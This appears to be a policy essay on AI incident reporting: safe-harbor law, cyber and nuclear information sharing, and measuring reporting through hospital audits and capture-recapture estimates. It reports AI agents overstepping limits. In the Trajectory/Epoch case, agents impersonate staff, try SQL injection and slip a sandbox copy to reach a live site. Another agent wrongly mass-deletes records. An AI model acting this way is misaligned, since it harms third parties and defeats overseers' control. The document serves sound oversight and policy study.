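A firm that avoids receiving warnings may still be liable for failing to act on them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, but the tugs had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied them at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to take a sensible precaution. A plaintiff could make the same argument against an AI company that stayed out of a cheap and useful warning scheme.

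The US law on cyber threats creates no duty to act on a warning and no liability for declining to take part in sharing. But it doesn't rule out an ordinary negligence claim, so a victim could still argue that a careful company would have acted. Excluding a duty to act makes sense because there are so many warnings that, after an accident, a lawyer could almost always find one that seemed to predict it. The government's automated sharing system took in 9,888,099 items in 2021, or about 27,000 a day, according to MeriTalk.

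An AI scheme that sent out ten detailed accounts a month would need such a clause much less. A better rule might protect a company that assessed each account within 30 days and recorded why it did or did not change its product. The company could then be held liable only if it ignored the warning or gave a bad reason.

### How cybersecurity companies share

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which collects warnings from its members and passes them on. In 1998, the US government began encouraging industries to set them up, and banks opened theirs the next year.

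Suppose a bank finds that thieves are emailing its staff a link to a fake login page. It sends its center the page's address and a copy of the email. The center's analysts check them, remove the bank's name if it wants to stay anonymous, and send them to the other members, who can block the page within minutes. A colour label shows how widely recipients may share the information. Red means that only the people in the exchange may see it, green means that the wider security community may see it, and "clear" means that anyone may publish it.

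This works partly because the bank has to admit little fault. It is the thieves' target, and sharing a web address reveals almost nothing about how well the bank protects itself. An account of the deletion would reveal more, because the lesson is about how the company designed its own agent. Cybersecurity is therefore a better model for sharing information about attacks on AI systems than about accidents.

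### What the law protects

Two US statutes encourage companies to share cybersecurity information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers voluntary sharing with the government and between companies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

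| | 2015 Act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| What firms send | Technical details of threats, weaknesses and defences | A report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom |
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue over sharing or receiving information in the way the Act allows | Nobody can sue over the filing of a report |
| Use as evidence | No general bar | Courts cannot admit the report or order its disclosure, and the same goes for records made solely to prepare it |
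| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange threat information and help each other, but may not fix prices or share customer lists or competitive plans | No exemption, because reports go to the government |
| Public records | Exempt | Exempt |
| Regulatory use | Governments cannot use the information to regulate a firm's lawful activities, but can draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules | Governments generally cannot regulate a firm using information that came solely from its report |
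| Privilege | Sending information to the federal government waives no privilege | Reporting waives no privilege |

Neither statute protects a company from claims over the failure itself. The 2015 Act's ban on regulatory enforcement is also limited. As worded in the U.S. Code, it covers "lawful" activities and those a company carries out under mandatory standards, so a regulator could argue that it doesn't cover security poor enough to break a rule. The Act also lets the government use the information it receives to prosecute hacking, as does the draft bill for the Cyber Safety Review Board.

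The 2015 Act's definitions fit AI accidents poorly. The Act protects the sharing of a "cyber threat indicator", which under the U.S. Code (2024) includes a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. Those controls guard against unauthorised efforts to interfere with a system. A jailbreak would often qualify, and so would the methods that OpenAI's agents used to get into Hugging Face. But the clinics' agent had permission to delete records and did not defeat a security control, so the company probably could not rely on the Act if it told competitors about the deletion.

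CIRCIA has two features that an AI law could copy. Under the U.S. Code, CISA must immediately check whether each report relates to a continuing threat and, where it can, quickly send other organisations anonymised warnings and defences. CIRCIA also gives firms an incentive to report before the agency asks. If a firm fails to report, CISA can request the information and then subpoena it, and may pass anything it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors or regulators.

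CIRCIA would leave the engineer's memo open to discovery, as the Cyber Safety Review Board bill would have. CIRCIA's definition in the U.S. Code also excludes events that put a system in imminent danger without compromising it, so companies would not have to report many near misses.

None of this binds private companies yet. Only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA until its detailed rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending in November. Many comments on the draft asked for a narrower scope. The rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

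### A law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). The renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, so it also covered companies that had kept sharing information during the gaps.

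The current stopgap ends on 11 December 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a House bill introduced on 8 December would extend the Act again, as part of a measure funding the government until 19 March. A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul wants to add a ban on government pressure on social media companies over what their users say.

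The lapses were a crude test of whether legal protection makes companies share. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen sharing change much without a long-term extension, and Computer Weekly also judged that the 2025 lapse had little effect. But established members already had contracts, habits and people they trusted at other companies, and they could reasonably expect Congress to renew the protections. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing, and most AI companies are in that position.

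### How much companies shared

Even when the 2015 Act was fully in force, companies made limited use of the government's free channel, Automated Indicator Sharing. The Record reports that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of threat indicators shared through the channel fell by 93% over the same period, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

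The fall in participants is better evidence of companies' reluctance than the 93% figure, because CISA attributed part of the 93% fall to a single federal partner that had stopped sending data. Some participants, though, may have moved to private channels that the figures leave out. Auditors attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The legal protections were the same in 2022 as in 2020, so a lack of protection cannot explain the decline.

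Participation had risen before that, but the information had not become much more useful. The Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022), found that the number of participants outside the federal government grew by 13% over 2019 and 2020, but that CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information they received. Two reviews later, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) asked CISA to decide whether to keep the system.

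These results suggest that legal protection makes sharing possible but does not give companies a strong reason to do it. Companies join a scheme and stay in it if they get information they can use.

### A shared deadline and a shared accident

In the late 1990s, companies feared that software storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. A supplier that warned customers about a faulty product was admitting a defect, and one that said its product was ready could be sued if it was wrong. Under the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998, if a company labelled a written statement as a readiness disclosure, an opponent generally could not use it in court to prove that what it said was true. A company that made an inaccurate statement was generally liable only if it had known the statement was wrong, meant to deceive, or been reckless about its accuracy. A temporary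 antitrust exemption also let competitors work together on repairs.

The Act did not excuse the failure itself, and its main protections covered statements made up to July 2001. It is hard to say how much the Act contributed, since every company faced the same deadline and securities regulators were also pressing them to disclose. But it shows that Congress can protect candour about one well-understood fault for a limited time. A comparable AI law might cover disclosures about hidden instructions that hijack agents, a weakness many products share.

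The nuclear industry relied more on self-interest. Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other power stations inspect each station about every two years, and INPO grades it. INPO also studies events at all the stations, recommends changes to the others, and checks during later inspections that they have made them, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

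Nuclear operators have reason to help each other because an accident at one station hurts them all. The public might turn against nuclear power, and federal law makes every operator contribute, up to roughly $160m per reactor, if an accident anywhere costs more than the owner's insurance covers. The operators' mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so an operator that hides problems from the inspectors risks a worse grade and higher premiums. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can still punish a station that ignores them.

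AI developers could create a similar common interest by contract or by law. Suppose six developers agreed to split equally any losses above $1bn from an accident at one of them. An accident costing $4bn would cost each of the other five $500m. If one of those five shared an account of a failure that reduced a rival's chance of such an accident by one percentage point, it would save itself $5m on average, far more than the $300,000 the account cost to write. The agreement would also cut the bill for the developer that caused the accident from $4bn to $1.5bn, so the group would need inspections and premiums like the nuclear industry's to keep its members careful.

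The comparison has an important limit because frontier developers compete for the same customers. In 1979, US utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help another station without losing customers.

### What the frontier developers share

Six of them already have an agreement. In March 2025 Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share three kinds of information:

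- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats of unauthorised access to models or tampering with them, such as the methods a group of hackers uses
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously in dangerous ways

Recipients may use the information only for listed purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. This restriction should make members less worried about helping a rival's products. It would be hard to enforce, though, because an engineer who learns why another company's agent misreads instructions can't easily forget it when working on the next commercial release.

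The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member companies. It doesn't say how many exchanges took place or give an example of a fault that one member fixed because of another's warning. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published jailbreak would help attackers, but a yearly count of exchanges would reveal nothing dangerous. Without that count, outsiders can't tell whether all six companies share information or some mostly receive it.

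The agreement is also deliberately narrow. Accidents are not a separate category, so a member would have to describe one as a vulnerability or a capability. The software company isn't a member, so it would not receive the warnings even if its agent ran on a member's model. The Forum says it wants to bring in other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments. It told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, which may help members speak freely.

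A government center could reach more companies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share AI security threats across critical infrastructure. If the center deals only with security threats, it will handle attacks better than accidents. It will also need staff. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding for cybersecurity across the federal government. He also wanted Congress to add AI vocabulary to the 2015 Act, such as "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its output. The Act excludes actions that only violate a consumer service's terms of service, so it is unclear whether it covers some of these attacks.

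### Publishing the failure

A company can avoid the problems of sharing failures only within a closed group by publishing them. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. A small software company can read these as easily as Google can, but so can plaintiffs. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish and how much to explain.

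*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident that two smaller organisations each gave an account of on 13 November 2026. In October, Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden parts of the site, impersonated named members of Epoch's staff, and tried an SQL injection, which means entering database commands where a website expects ordinary text from a visitor. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back to it twice.

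Trajectory's account includes its own mistakes, such as a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Other testing companies can learn from this because their managers also take leave. Epoch proposed that testers should get informed consent beforehand, monitor agents during a test and report fully afterwards.

Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it could be sure the other would publish, and compares such reports to the safety records that insurers built up for ships and electrical goods before governments regulated them. This explanation is plausible here, but it won't apply when a developer is the only one who knows about an incident. Trajectory also had little reason to fear a lawsuit, because nobody was hurt. The two accounts are good evidence that organisations will describe near misses in detail without legal protection, but much weaker evidence of what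 they would do after an injury.

### What a useful account contains

To be useful, an account has to let an engineer elsewhere look for the same fault. The software company could send its competitors this:

> An office agent with permission to delete records in bulk removed tens of thousands from a customer's database after a user asked it to clear duplicates. It had treated every record with a missing field as a duplicate. No person had to confirm the deletion, and the newest backup was several weeks old. Other firms can check for the fault by giving an agent 100 different records, with one field left blank in 20 of them, and asking it to remove duplicates. An agent without the fault will delete none. We now require a person to confirm bulk deletions. This limits the damage but does not correct the matching error, which could also affect tools that merge records. An earlier test had shown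 the behaviour, but we released the agent without the fix.

The test is the most valuable part because a competitor can run it in an afternoon without knowing anything else about the product. The warning about merging tools is almost as valuable, and a lawyer-led investigation would probably have left it out.

The account leaves out the patients, the clinics, the product and the date. It gives the number of deleted records as "tens of thousands" because a reader could match the exact figure, 40,000, to a news story. It also leaves out who postponed the fix and why. Competitors can check their agents without this information, but the patient's lawyer and the regulator need it, so it belongs in the mandatory report.

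When a company describes a failure to its competitors, the hardest fact to include is that an earlier test had found the problem. Other companies could learn from it to check whether bad results reach the people who decide on a release, but anyone who identifies the company can use it as proof that the company knew. Without legal protection, the company will probably leave that fact out. An AI sharing law could change this by combining CIRCIA's rule against using incident reports as evidence with the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and by covering failures as well as attacks.

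The company should usually also name the underlying model and its version, so that other customers can check whether they use the same one. Because three providers supply most of the market, the provider's name alone would rarely identify the company. If outsiders could trigger the fault with a particular hidden instruction, the company should first send the exact wording to the model's developer and give everyone else only a general description. It should release the rest once a fix is available.

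## Measuring whether reporting improves safety

Suppose a state offers a safe harbor, punishes concealment and sends useful accounts of failures to every developer, and a year later reported incidents have doubled from 100 to 200. AI agents may be failing more often, or companies may be admitting more of their failures. If reports had halved, the agents might have become safer, or the companies might have become better at hiding failures.

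The HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed administrators at 34 US hospitals for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), and ten of them said their data were sometimes hard to interpret. For example, a rise in one kind of report could mean more harm or better reporting. For the same reason, the jump in Danish air traffic controllers' reports in 2001 could not show that flying had become safer.

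### What to measure besides the count

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known incidents reported | Of the incidents that auditors or victims found on their own, the share the firm had also reported | Outsiders mostly find the conspicuous ones |
| Delay | Days from incident to discovery and, separately, from discovery to report | A firm that searches its old logs looks slower |
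| Share of near misses | Near misses divided by all reports | Firms can pad their reports with trivial events |
| Completeness | Share of reports that give the cause, the model version and earlier tests | A complete report can still be wrong |
| Repairs confirmed | Share of faults that someone outside the team retested after the fix | The retest may cover only the original case |
| Recurrence | How often the same fault appears at other firms after a warning, relative to use | A warning makes firms look, so recurrences may rise at first |

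Four incidents at Anthropic, like the breach of Australia's Medicare site, show why a measure of delay should separate the time taken to discover an incident from the time taken to disclose it. In each, testers told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fourth happened in January and that Anthropic found it only in August. An earlier review had missed it, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Anthropic published its account on 9 September, so it took about seven months to discover the incident and about another month to disclose it.

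Finding the January incident lengthened Anthropic's average delay, although it left the public better off. An agency can avoid penalising such searches by grouping incidents by the month they happened and revising the figures as older ones are found. The case also illustrates recurrence, because the same outside partner had built all four tests. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident at once, it could probably have corrected the setup before newer models ran in it.

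An agency also has to decide what counts as one incident. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month period in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. An agency could count this as one incident or as 133 million. Either choice is defensible, but switching between them would make the yearly totals impossible to compare.

The share of near misses can help explain a rising count of reports. Suppose reports of actual harm stay at 20 a year while reports of near misses rise from 80 to 180. If serious harm is hard to hide, companies have probably become more candid. If both kinds of report double while use stays the same, the agents are probably getting worse. But even serious harm may go unreported. In the 2012 hospital audit, staff had reported only 2 of the 18 worst events, which had killed patients or permanently disabled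 them.

### Checking hospital reports against patient records

The inspectors could calculate that figure because they did not rely on the hospitals to report harm. They took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, who had left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the patients' records for signs of harm. Doctors then reviewed 420 cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors asked each hospital whether its incident reporting systems contained the events found among its patients.

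They repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in 2025.

| | Patients from October 2008 | Patients from October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found in records | 302 | 299 |
| Events for which hospitals replied | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital's systems | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
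| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Share of all Medicare patients harmed | 27% | 25% |

The share of harm captured more than doubled, but the share of patients harmed barely changed. Reporting may still have helped, since harm might have risen without it. But hospitals cannot prevent much harm with reports they don't act on. They investigated 28 of the 40 events captured in the first audit and changed a policy after five. Of the 48 events captured in the second audit that inspectors had enough information about, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

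Part of the increase in capture may also have little to do with candour. In the second audit, hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. An AI developer could similarly search its agents' logs without waiting for an engineer to report a failure.

In the first audit, administrators thought that staff had not recognised 62% of all the events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. None of the 34 hospitals with a captured event kept a list of what staff had to report. Staff reported every patient fall, as hospitals had trained them to do, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Administrators did not give fear of lawsuits as a reason for the missing reports, although they were guessing at other people's motives. The inspectors, however, thought worries about liability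 might have led some hospitals to withhold records from the audit.

Legal privilege would have done little to encourage reports from a nurse who did not think an infection counted as harm. AI companies probably have the same problem when an agent quietly exceeds its permissions and staff do not see it as an incident. A clear list of reportable events and some training may therefore produce more internal reports than legal protection would.

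Hospitals also fail to tell outside authorities about some of the harm events they capture. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that hospitals had reported five. Hospitals had sent states only one of the eight required reports, and two of the seven missing reports concerned events that contributed to deaths. These numbers are small, but the hospitals already knew about all 15 events, so penalties for not reporting could help increase compliance.

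### Estimating how many incidents nobody found

The hospital auditors could search nearly complete medical records. When two sources each contain only some of the incidents, a method called capture-recapture can still estimate roughly how many are missing from both, based on how many appear in both. Biologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch has marks.

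Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, an independent monitor finds 30, and 12 appear in both lists. The developers reported 12 of the monitor's 30, which is 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports are 40% of the total, so

*estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100*.

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so an estimated 42 are in neither list. Only 12 incidents appear in both, so the true total could be anywhere from about 65 to 130, even if chance is the only source of error.

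The calculation assumes that the sources are independent. The monitor must be no more likely to find an incident that developers reported than one they did not. In practice both will tend to notice the same conspicuous events, such as an agent that takes down a public website. Suppose the truth looks like this:

| | True number | Developers report | Monitor finds | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
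| Conspicuous incidents | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Obscure incidents | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| All incidents | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100, but the true total is 180, so developers reported 22% of incidents, not the 40% the formula implies. Both sources tend to pick up conspicuous incidents, which makes their overlap too large. The formula therefore underestimates the total and makes the companies look more candid than they are. An analyst who can sort incidents by how noticeable they are can apply the formula to each group separately, which here gives the correct totals of 30 and 150. But an estimate that depends on two overlapping incidents would change substantially with one more or one fewer.

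The estimate can also be too high. If the agency de-identifies reports so thoroughly that it recognises only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 150. The agency therefore needs a code that links reports about the same incident without revealing the firm.

### Who checks the monitor?

An AI auditor could copy the hospital design by drawing a random sample of agents' tasks, having software flag the suspicious ones and asking engineers to examine those. But if one task in a million goes wrong, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain no incidents. The auditor would have to concentrate on risky tasks, such as bulk deletions, or have software search everything. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts shows that a full search is feasible, but the result of such a search depends on how well the software recognises incidents.

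Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In October 2026, METR staff assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

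METR's review was relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's description of its monitors but not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The finding still matters for interpreting Anthropic's incident figures, because a company with weak monitoring may honestly report few incidents, and its public description of that monitoring may not reveal the weakness.

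Auditors could test this more directly by planting staged incidents in the logs. If they plant 100 and the monitor flags 60, it probably misses about four in ten real incidents too, so 30 real detections would imply about 50 real incidents. Staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the true number is higher. Auditors should avoid using the developer's own model to read the logs, because both searches would tend to miss the same incidents. Customer complaints and insurance claims would be more independent, but they would miss incidents that occurred during the developer's own tests.

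### What public databases can show

Public databases are the easiest source to consult. The AI Incident Database contained about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, most of them from media reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the database's entries on self-driving cars against California's more complete record. The state requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and disclose the miles they drive each year.

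From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for delays of up to six months did little to raise it. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The results agreed 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. The criticism is more credible because McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper.

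The database can still show that a kind of failure has happened, and its reports often explain how. Abraham and colleagues could also use it to estimate when Waymo and Cruise started or expanded their services in California. But the database cannot show how common a failure is or whether it is becoming more common. Its data for the most recent months are especially unreliable, because self-driving incidents took 170 days on average to appear.

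Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky an AI system is without a measure of how much it is used. Suppose an agent causes 50 incidents in 10 billion tasks one year and 100 incidents in 40 billion tasks the next. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 5 to 2.5 per billion tasks. California can calculate such rates for cars because it collects their mileage. The incident reports required by the state frontier-AI laws do not include a comparable measure of use.

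Choosing the unit is harder for AI than for cars, because an agent may spend two minutes on one task and three days on the next. For the software company's fault, the number of bulk deletions would be a better unit than the number of tasks. A poor substitute can mislead. For example, Abraham and colleagues estimated the use of deepfake tools by counting how many programmers had bookmarked them on the website GitHub, which is a weak measure of how many fakes people made.

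### Testing a safe harbor

A state that adopts a safe harbor and then counts reports cannot tell whether the law, publicity or wider use of AI caused any change in their number. It needs to compare firms covered by the safe harbor with similar firms that are not yet covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended policies that generate evidence for later decisions, and a safe harbor could do this if lawmakers introduced it in stages.

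Suppose health regulators offer a safe harbor from January 2028 and financial regulators from January 2029. Auditors check logs in both sectors throughout and find that, between 2027 and 2028, the share of incidents that firms had reported rises from 20% to 45% in health and from 20% to 25% in finance. Since finance gained five points without a safe harbor, the safe harbor probably accounts for about 20 of the 25 points gained in health. If serious harm per billion tasks fell from 10 to 9 in both sectors, however, the safe harbor has produced more reports but no measurable gain in safety so far.

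A lottery should decide which sector starts reporting first. If agencies choose their own dates, those whose sector has just had a scandal may start earliest, and a scandal would lead to more reports anyway. The study of companies that reported their own environmental violations had a similar weakness, since managers who came forward may already have decided to improve.

Staggering the relief by state would work for clinics and local software companies, much as it did for doctors when states passed apology laws at different times. It would work badly for frontier developers because they operate in every state, and a developer that gained relief in one could still face fines and lawsuits in the others. There are also so few frontier developers that one company's change of policy could account for the whole measured effect.

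Comparing sectors would also hide the benefit of reporting if finance firms repaired their agents after reading about failures in health care, because harm would fall in both sectors. For minor faults, an agency could send each account to firms in random order over several weeks and check how many still had the fault before and after receiving it. Delaying a warning about a dangerous fault for an experiment would be indefensible.

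Several results would count against a safe harbor:

- The audited share of incidents reported rises no faster where firms have relief. The government is then giving up penalties for nothing.
- Reports increase, but only for trivial events.
- Firms report more serious incidents, but after several years neither harm per task nor recurrence at other firms has fallen faster than in the comparison group. The fault may then lie in how the agency uses the reports, so it should fix that before offering more relief.
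- Serious harm per task rises relative to the comparison group. This would suggest that firms are taking less care because failures cost them less, and would be the strongest reason to repeal the law.

Lawmakers should set the thresholds before the trial starts. They could, for example, end the relief after two years unless the audited share has risen by at least ten percentage points more than in the comparison sector. They would need to wait longer for the safety results, because serious incidents are rare and a single bad accident could greatly change a year's figures.
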